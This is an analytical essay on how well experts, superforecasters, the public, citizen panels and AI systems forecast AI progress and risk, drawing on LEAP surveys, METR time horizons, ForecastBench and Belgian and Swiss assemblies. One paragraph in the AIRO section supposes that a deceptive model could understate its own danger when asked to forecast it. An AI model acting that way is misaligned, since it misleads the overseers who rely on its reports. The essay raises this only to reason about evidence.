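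At its launch, LEAP had about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute picked the public group from keen participants in earlier research and weights their answers to match the American population. These participants are probably more patient with surveys than most people, and may be better informed.

LEAP is a panel in the sense that it surveys the same people repeatedly. Respondents fill in the survey alone and can explain their answers in writing, but they don't discuss them. LEAP therefore measures what each group believes and provides no evidence about the effects of deliberation. Not all members think for long about their answers, either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes the forecasts he made as a member as "rushed".

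### The survey of April and May 2026

Two questions in this round concerned a measurement by METR, an AI evaluator. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff time skilled people on software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%. If that horizon is eight hours, the model should succeed about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself usually needs much less time.

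The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these results:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI reaches an 80% horizon of eight hours (median) | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

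The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026 but differed by up to nine years on when AI would reach the eight-hour mark. The public's two medians imply very different rates of progress. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3 hours by December meant one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, and the public's median forecast was that this would take ten years, or about seven years per doubling. The experts' medians imply roughly three years per doubling, and the superforecasters' imply 10 to 20 months. METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

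Many respondents probably never compared their two answers, though some may have had a reason to expect a sudden slowdown, and medians from separate questions need not describe any one person. Others may have misread the question, hurriedly imagining ordinary office work when METR's tasks are self-contained and have results a computer can check. A discussion, or just a better briefing, might have fixed either problem.

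### What has happened since

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two medians.

Later progress is harder to express in hours. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it was running out of hard tasks. On 20 November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are improving fast and getting harder to measure. The models were weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

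Estimates of the current 80% horizon differ widely. In October, Todd thought it was on track to reach about 6 hours by the end of the year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) discusses an estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That figure is extrapolated from models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks; METR did not measure it. If it is even roughly right, AI passed the eight-hour mark in 2026, more than a year before the superforecasters' median forecast and about eleven years before the public's.

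Naam himself thinks such figures badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares the 26.7 hours with data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, and gets ratios of 133 and 177, which imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. His critics reply that some of those real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which he had little data on, may be far ahead. Still, a forecast of 2037 can be badly wrong about METR's tasks without being obviously wrong about a day of office work, which may be what a citizen panel cares about.

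### Who has been closest so far

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have scored the resolved LEAP questions by group. Todd made his own tally in October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less.

For example, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most members' forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, his forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average in all three groups, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

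Todd chose the examples, and the date of his tally also biases it toward forecasts that were too low. By October, progress may already have passed a forecast for December, but a forecast that looks too high could still come true. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for instance, may prove too optimistic. These biases make the errors look more one-sided than they were, though they can hardly explain the gap between 32% and 94%.

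Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

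Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The large errors so far have been in forecasts of AI capabilities, where ordinary citizens have the least knowledge of their own to contribute.

### How far each group changed its mind

LEAP asked twice, about nine months apart, how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents divided 100% probability among the levels of a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

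| Group | Average, summer 2025 | Average, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved more than five times as far as the public, so the gap between them doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, so the small average change doesn't hide large changes by most of them. Another 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one.

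Several AI results during those months exceeded almost everyone's expectations, which is a good reason to revise forecasts upwards. Revising a forecast doesn't necessarily improve it, though, and no one can score forecasts about 2040 yet. The superforecasters had started well below the experts and closed about half of the gap. The public's forecasts hardly changed. Its members may not have heard about the results, or may not have seen why a score on a mathematics test should change their view of 2040.

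This is a problem for citizen panels, which usually meet once and then publish. Even an excellent forecast from the summer of 2025 would have been out of date by the following spring, unless someone had paid for the panel to meet again.

On at least one question, the public's answers were close to the experts'. When asked whether AI would make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships, 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of the experts answered worse, compared with 50.9% of the superforecasters. People have direct experience of relationships, so their views may deserve more weight here, but this question will be very hard to score.

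### A question that did not measure a probability

The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. No official statistic can show which scenario has come true, so the institute planned to have LEAP's members judge. It asked respondents to predict what share of the members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Its report presented these predicted shares as if they were the scenarios' probabilities.

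Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post noticed the difference, and one published a full explanation. The institute corrected both the report and the post.

To see why the wording matters, let p be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of members who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it weren't. The respondent should then answer

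expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Experts rarely agree completely, so a might be 80% and b 15%. In that case, someone certain that progress won't be rapid should still answer 15%, and someone who answers 25% thinks the chance of rapid progress is only about 15%. A reader who took the 25% as a probability would considerably overestimate how likely this person thinks rapid progress is.

In its 2026 survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This wording avoids the problem because it describes a single event, so the answer is an ordinary probability. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters.

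The episode is mildly encouraging for lay panels, because spotting the error took careful reading rather than knowledge of AI. Citizens who ask exactly what a number means can sometimes catch errors that specialists missed.

### ForecastBench and the public's fall in rank

AI systems now make forecasts too. The institute tests them on ForecastBench, which uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Most entrants can see the website's current probability, or "price", when they answer a market question.

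The institute also collected forecasts from superforecasters and the public in 2024. At first, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The public's forecasts had not got worse, but about 20 newer entries had overtaken them. A rank depends on how many competitors enter and doesn't show how large the gap is.

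Superforecasters still led at that point, by 0.017 on the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. LEAP's members expected it to take longer. The median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The three groups were in the same order as for the eight-hour tasks.

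In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters' scores and those of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for recent news, also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

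By 11 August, Cassi's system had 76.6 on these questions and the superforecasters had 75.6. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported scores on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Here higher is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

### Objections to the finding of parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the result, complained that the human forecasts in ForecastBench were two years old. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it admits that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*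 adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although they normally do best in teams that keep revising their forecasts. This complaint is fair, especially for readers interested in deliberation, because ForecastBench left out the discussion that is supposed to improve forecasts.

The comparison found no difference, but with only 57 resolved human questions, it could easily have missed a real gap in either direction. The institute makes much the same point when it describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

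A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that ForecastBench gave superforecasters the advantage of aggregation by comparing their median forecast with a single AI model's. This objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

The most serious doubt is that an AI system can score rather well by copying the price it is shown, for example by answering 36% when the price is 36%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

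Dominus calculated that on 11 August, someone who submitted every price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, only 4.7 points below the superforecasters and 5.7 below Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so access to them does not make the comparison with the AI systems unfair, but the comparison measures only how much a forecaster can add to a crowd's estimate.

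The institute's own test models scored 68.1 with the market price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Vaticinus Research, a forecasting company, found in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) that leading models add almost nothing to a market price and that larger models add no more than smaller ones. It also found that the superforecasters of 2024 added about ten times as much as the models.

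### Where the contest stands now

Live contests avoid the problem of the frozen human baseline. Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots", on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
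|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the result depends on choosing good bots.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The institute also announced a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Until its results are in, the sensible reading is that the best AI systems are about as good as the best people on ordinary short-term questions, and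 clearly better than the public.

### What discussion could still add

An organiser can therefore cheaply give a lay panel better forecasts than its members would make themselves. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

A panel that discusses an AI system's forecast and adjusts it could easily make it worse. Suppose the AI's estimate typically misses by 5 percentage points and the panel's by 15, and that their errors are unrelated. If the panel settles halfway between the two, the typical error is √(5² + 15²)/2, or about 7.9 points, compared with 5 for the AI's forecast alone. The best mixture gives the panel's estimate a weight of just 10%, which lowers the typical error from 5 points to 4.7. Even this small gain shrinks if the members see the AI's number first, because their errors are then no longer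 independent of the AI's.

Discussion could add more by giving the AI system new information. Facts that members know from work, such as a hospital ward dropping its note-taking tool, may not be online. The organisers could give these facts to the system, ask it to forecast again, and see whether its forecast changes. This would also record what the citizens contributed, which almost none of the earlier panels did.

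Citizens could also help choose the forecasting questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on data that didn't exist or had ambiguous conditions. Most citizens would also need help, because they have no training in writing such questions. But they know what they want to find out, and few parents would first ask about a technical measure such as AI's 80% time horizon on software tasks.

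A panel can also examine the reasoning behind a forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies together, along with the AI systems' written reasons. Someone who works in a hospital or a school could read those reasons and challenge a forecast that rests on a false assumption about their workplace.

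Policy panels often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious accident would be with and without a government requirement for outside testing. Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two conditions will come true. A panel should probably trust an AI system less on such questions than its ForecastBench results suggest.

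### If the panel defers to AI about AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. According to the institute, the models search the web and give probabilities with short reasons every week. They also forecast how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower. The institute calls these forecasts a supplement to asking people.

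A panel might want help because experts disagree. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about the cold war. Estimates of AI risk differ at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% estimate for human extinction within a few decades with experts' 2% estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

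But the AI systems' reputation comes from other kinds of questions, many of them about share prices, economic statistics and events that already had a market price. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considered the outcome nearly certain. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The score of 51.5 without prices probably understates how well AIRO's models would do, since they can do research. But they will find the experts' published estimates and may largely repeat them. A panel that hears 2% from the experts and 2% from the AI might then believe that two independent sources agree.

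The models may also underestimate AI progress, as people have, because they learned from human writing, much of which predicted slower progress than occurred. Or they may avoid this error by extrapolating trends more consistently than people do. ForecastBench's overall scores don't show which is true, because they don't separate questions about AI from the rest.

When a company uses the model it wants to release to forecast how dangerous that model is, a low estimate may not be evidence of safety. A safe model that forecasts well would produce a low estimate, but so would a dangerous, deceptive one. If both would do so equally often, the forecast should not change anyone's view of the risk. Forecasts from several competing developers' models would be better evidence, especially if the models are older and have already been studied, though models trained on similar data may still make similar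 mistakes.

A list of comparison probabilities swayed the public's estimates of extinction risk, and a forecast from an AI system known for its accuracy would probably sway members at least as much. If the organisers show the AI's forecast before members have written down their own, they will not find out whether any member had a reason to disagree.

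## Citizen panels on AI in Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium chaired the meetings of the European Union's ministers in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry used the occasion to bring 60 citizens together to discuss AI. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met to discuss AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers of both panels published detailed reports, which show that participants wrote almost no forecasts after several days of discussion.

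### The Belgian panel of 2024

The organisers posted 16,200 invitations, and 1,170 people (about 7%) said yes, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024). The organisers then chose the 60 members by a lottery that took account of region, language, age, sex and social background. They gave young people extra places, so 38% of the members were aged 16 to 24. Members received €320 and free childcare, and only three dropped out.

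The members met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. The organisers asked them how they saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. On the first weekend, members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts and chose sub-themes such as health, work and defence. On the second, they discussed what was desirable and undesirable in each sub-theme. On the third, experts commented on the drafts, and the members voted on nine key messages.

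Two of the organisers' decisions discouraged forecasting. They asked for a broad vision, partly because they feared that anything technical would soon be out of date. They also kept the workings of AI out of the discussions, because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". This makes sense for a panel asked only about its values, but one of the set questions was about risks, which are hard to judge without some idea of what the technology will soon be able to do.

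The organisers ran an "AI test" to see whether AI software could transcribe and summarise the debates. The sound recorded by a laptop in the middle of the table was often too poor, but the hall's own microphones worked very well, and the summaries mostly matched the facilitators' notes. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, call the transcription trial unsuccessful. They attended all three weekends, so they may have seen the laptops fail.

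The organisers report no test of the members' knowledge, so nobody can tell how much they learned. At least one thing they learned looks wrong. They wrote in the final report that a video with 14 billion views uses as much energy as every household in Ghent uses in a year. In early 2024, only one YouTube video had that many views, a two-minute children's song, "Baby Shark". If Ghent has about 130,000 households that each use 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the claim implies about 32 watt-hours per view. That is enough to run a small electric heater for the length of the song, which seems far too high.

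### More trust and less worry

The members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and at the end. These are some of their average scores, where 1 means complete disagreement and 5 complete agreement:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |
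| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The three dropouts can't explain the rise in trust. Even if all three had given the lowest possible score at the start, leaving them out would have raised the average by less than 0.1.

The choice of witnesses might explain why the members became less negative about AI. More than 40 experts took part, and Petit and Oleart report that the organisers changed the line-up for the last weekend because they thought the members had been too critical of AI and wanted to "re-balance" this. The members completed the second questionnaire at the end of that weekend. The change of speakers and the lack of a comparison group make the result weak evidence about the effects of deliberation.

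The statement about employment is the closest to a forecast in the questionnaire, though it has no date or number. The drop to 1.5 is odd, because the members' own report lists five ways AI could hurt workers, including unemployment and lower pay. Perhaps they thought good policy would prevent these harms. Or they may have come to expect as many new jobs as lost ones, which would be a real change of forecast, but the questionnaire doesn't show which explanation is right.

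### The Swiss assembly of 2025

The Swiss organisers sent a survey to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the federal statistics office. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the assembly, and the members' average position on a political scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right) was 4.95.

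Over two weekends, the members heard from experts and politicians, sorted their concerns into eight groups, narrowed these to five issues and drafted proposals for each. The 39 members who completed an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, as the Belgians had. Opinion moved the other way in the 2008 American forum on human enhancement, so discussion doesn't always make people more favourable to a technology.

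The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation. The Center's co-director, Marcel Salathé, gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. One of the resulting proposals is for lasting public funding of AI research, and its examples include EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL researchers helped build. The members may have wanted this anyway. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, the proposal would be more convincing if another organisation had hosted the assembly.

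### What the citizens wrote

The summaries of the nine Belgian messages contain 30 separate statements. The Swiss report counts 20 proposals but numbers only 19. Sorted by their main point, they look like this:

| Kind of statement | Belgium | Switzerland | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability forecasts | 0 | 0 | None |
| Impact forecasts | 1 | 0 | People will accept a decision more readily if they can see how and why it was made (Belgium) |
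| Named risks | 2 | 0 | Deepfakes can sway citizens and destroy reputations (Belgium) |
| Value judgments | 5 | 0 | AI should help people, not replace them (Belgium) |
| Policy demands | 22 | 19 | Take AI's ecological footprint into account (Belgium); tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses (Switzerland) |

Another reader might move a few of the Belgian statements to a different row, but no sensible sorting would produce many forecasts.

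The rest of the two reports is a little more detailed. Petit and Oleart count 14 references to risks in the full text of the Belgian messages. Five of the Swiss proposals mention a specific harm; two mention job losses, and the other three mention dependency on AI, scams and cybercrime. The Swiss panel's value judgments are mostly in the preamble, where the members reject an "all-AI" world and ask that everyone remain free not to use the technology.

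The Belgian panel's closest statements to a capability forecast were that AI's computing power will produce research results much faster and that it could help make nuclear fusion work. The panel gave no date for either. Its only numbers about the future were that AI will probably change 60% of jobs and eliminate 7%. It attributed these to the International Monetary Fund and added that specialists did not yet have an accurate forecast.

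The Belgian report improves on the Danish ones in one respect by printing the objections of members who voted against a message or abstained. One thought making polluters pay for AI's energy use would mainly punish research. Another said the panel knew too little about economics to include a message on it. A third agreed with the message on human oversight but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

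### Who decided whether to discuss frontier risks

Neither panel had a separate topic on frontier risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control.

In Belgium, the question about risks was open, and the members chose the sub-themes themselves. They asked for stronger defences against cyberattacks that use AI, and insisted that people remain responsible for what machines do in war. They wrote nothing about biological weapons or AI that nobody can control, although nobody had formally excluded these subjects. One member, however, contributed a poem that compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom.

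The members could hardly have gone much further with the material they had. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers gave no briefing at the start but circulated a list of books, films and television series that included *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Black Mirror*. So the members may have met the idea of a machine that turns on its makers mainly as science fiction. The moderators also influenced the agenda. When a member pointed out that talks on military AI kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

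The Swiss case is more surprising, because the survey had shown a clear interest in the subject. Of the respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. This option received 21% of all choices, compared with 9% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to keeping AI under control. Only the preamble addresses control, with a call to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

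The members chose the five issues themselves, so the organisers did not simply veto the topic of losing control of AI. But the published programme describes no talk on how developers might lose control of a powerful system. The talks it describes cover the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, Swiss projects and regulation. It is also much easier to draft a proposal on retraining than one on uncontrollable AI, especially in a single day.

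A narrow question had the same effect in a third case. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in which about 20 Brussels residents discussed how an imaginary AI system should ration electricity during shortages. The jurors listed values and conditions and decided which households should come first. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped design the jury, conclude that its format narrowed the problems people could raise. A jury that has to say how an AI system should ration electricity will have trouble arguing against using AI for this at all.

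### What governments and companies did with the results

On 25 May 2024, the Belgian members presented their report to policymakers, companies and the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, acknowledges some distance between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. For instance, the members thought the law should treat deepfakes as high-risk rather than low-risk.

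EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the panel was poorly timed to change it. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, promised that the members' vision would inform the policies of the Belgian government and the European Commission. According to AGE Platform Europe, a network for older people, Commission vice-president Dubravka Šuica said at the final event that "we should ensure we leave no one behind", which was one of the panel's slogans. Nobody seems to have named a law, budget or company policy that the panel changed.

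Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", by which they mean using citizens to make policies that already suited large technology companies look democratic. They argue that the members' economic proposals favoured private investment and low taxes, and that the report pays little attention to social and environmental effects. This part of their criticism is overstated, because the members devoted one of the nine messages to AI's environmental effects and suggested a robot tax and a universal basic income. Their criticism of the choice of witnesses is stronger, because they found no trade unionists or digital rights campaigners among them, although the panel discussed jobs and privacy.

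The Swiss report is more recent. The EPFL AI Center offers it as a contribution to the political debate, and Salathé hopes to hold similar assemblies in the rest of the country. The center's announcement mentions no response from the Swiss government or any company.

### Do lay people notice harms that experts miss?

Li and colleagues point out that most existing lists of AI harms come from experts or incident analyses, and that the public may lack the vocabulary to report harms. Several research teams have now asked ordinary people directly, but none of these studies involved a citizen panel.

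*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited for a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Each answered the questions alone, in about 25 minutes. Participants imagined uses for an AI system like today's and for a much better one five to ten years later. They then chose one use and described what could go wrong if people misused the system, if it worked badly, and if nobody ever developed it for that purpose.

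When asked about misuse, 35% of respondents named social or psychological effects such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, and 33% named economic ones. Mun and colleagues compared the answers with a 2023 list by Irene Solaiman and other experts. Respondents added distrust of AI and of institutions, as well as stalled progress. They seldom mentioned environmental harm or the working conditions of people who label data for AI, both of which the experts had discussed.

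These additions are modest. The experts' list, as Kieslich and colleagues summarize it, already had a category for trustworthiness, so the lay answers mostly added detail. More interestingly, 5.8% of participants, or about 17 people, brought up human extinction when asked about misuse, so lay people can evidently think of the most extreme risk without a prompt. If the Belgian and Swiss members were anything like them, a few probably thought of it too, but it was dropped as the members agreed on a short list.

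The survey also measured the harm of not developing a technology, which lists of harms usually leave out. When Mun and colleagues tested which ratings predicted whether people wanted their chosen use developed, this harm had the strongest effect (a coefficient of 0.27). The harm from misuse had almost none (−0.08, which could easily be chance). In the simple model of a release decision, these people gave more weight to C, the benefits lost by holding back, than to L, the loss if things go wrong. But they had chosen the uses themselves, and most people would probably choose a use they wanted.

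The stories about AI and the news that Kieslich and colleagues collected allow a fairer comparison, because professionals and lay people did the same task. Of the 50 specific harms in their table of results, 11 appear only in the news consumers' stories, five only in the technology developers' and four only in the content creators', even though the consumers were the smallest group, with 35 of the 119 stories. The consumers' 11 include media fatigue, a monopoly on opinion and the loss of critical engagement with the news, but also copyright and cybersecurity, which experts have not overlooked. Only the developers wrote about losing control of AI. With so few stories, a harm can be unique to one group because a single person mentioned it.

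*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) applies the same method to personal chatbots and examines how the effects people foresee relate to their background and attitudes to AI.

The best example of a harm that experts missed comes from people who grieved when a company shut down an AI companion they had grown attached to. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) studied harms that people described on Reddit, a discussion website, and found no direct equivalent of this grief in any expert list the researchers reviewed. The study also distinguished four kinds of privacy harm, while the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue from MIT, has a single category. People rarely described harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage or the concentration of power, partly because individuals find it hard to trace them to a particular product.

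This is good evidence that lay people can fill gaps in expert lists, but not that they can foresee such harms, since the companions had already gone. It also required no deliberation. An organisation that wants to find such harms early would probably do better to read thousands of posts every month than to convene 40 people once.

The Belgian panel may have added a new risk, that governments would raise the retirement age because AI makes work easier. An employee would probably think of this before an engineer would, and later readers could check it if the panel had named a country and a year. But the organisers didn't first record which risks the experts had listed, so we can't tell whether the idea was new. A 2012 study of geoengineering did compare citizens' and specialists' criteria directly.

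Expert lists are an imperfect standard too. The survey behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance, but not a record of accurate forecasts. If a lay list includes a harm that such experts left out, either group could be wrong.

### No scored forecasts from a citizen panel on AI

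A limited search of research papers from mid-2024 onwards found no citizen panel or deliberative poll on AI in which members gave dated or probabilistic forecasts before and after discussion and those forecasts were later scored. One may be documented elsewhere, such as in a government or charity report.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, already have most of the design needed to test whether deliberation improves forecasts. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the questionnaire again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), researchers have used these polls to measure changes in policy opinions and gains in knowledge. Pollsters already score the knowledge questions against right answers, so they would only have to add questions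 whose answers are not yet known.

According to Pop Stefanija and Heyman, a citizens' jury suits choices that involve values and have no clear right answer. This is the usual advice, and it suggests that juries are less suited to forecasting.

Other projects have covered parts of the gap. The LEAP surveys ask the public for dated forecasts about AI but include no discussion. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* reports an experiment that collected forecasts before and after an exchange of arguments, but the forecasters were language models. The experiment's instructions would suit people too. Each model read two other forecasts and the reasons for them, had to identify evidence it had not considered, and was told it did not have to change its estimate. This last instruction could reduce the pressure to conform that worries critics of consensus conferences.

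The Swiss organisers unintentionally came close to a proper test. Their survey asked whether AI would replace or deeply transform the respondent's own job within five years. Of the 734 respondents, who included the 40 future assembly members, 34% thought this likely and 39% unlikely. The 137 of the 177 volunteers who did not end up in the assembly were a natural comparison group. If the organisers had asked both groups again at the end of November, they could have seen whether the members' forecasts had changed more than the others'. If they had also sent the briefing to half of the 137, they could have separated the effect of reading from that of discussion. The groups are small, so a difference of less than about 18 percentage points between members and non-members could easily be chance.

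In late 2030, EPFL could still ask the respondents what happened to their jobs. That would show how well they predicted their own working lives, but not whether four days of discussion would have helped. An Irish parliamentary committee has called for a citizens' assembly on AI, and the organisers of such an assembly could test both by adding a few questionnaires.

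## Citizens and specialists appraising geoengineering, 2012

The Belgian and Swiss panels mostly wrote demands, so readers can't tell exactly what the members expected AI to do or how much they cared about each effect. In Deliberative Mapping, participants answer these two questions separately and in numbers. Specialists follow the same steps as citizens, so their answers can be compared.

In deliberative mapping, participants choose the options to compare and the criteria for judging them, score how well each option does on each criterion, and weight the criteria by how much they matter. They don't have to agree on a joint report. According to the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, the aim is to reveal differences of opinion, although common ground may emerge too. In *Deliberative mapping*, Burgess, Stirling and colleagues (2007) describe how they developed the method on the shortage of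 donor kidneys, and a 2004 trial applied it to radioactive waste. The study that compares citizens and specialists most closely took place in Norfolk, England, in 2012, and dealt with geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion. Suppose two people score two options out of 100 on efficacy and safety, and both assign the same scores. The first gives efficacy a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

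| Option | Efficacy | Safety | First person's total | Second person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 62 | 44 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 62 |

The first person prefers A and the second prefers B, though they agree on how effective and safe each option is. If w is the weight on efficacy, A's score is 20 + 60w and B's is 70 − 20w, so A ranks higher when w is above 0.625 and B ranks higher when it is below.

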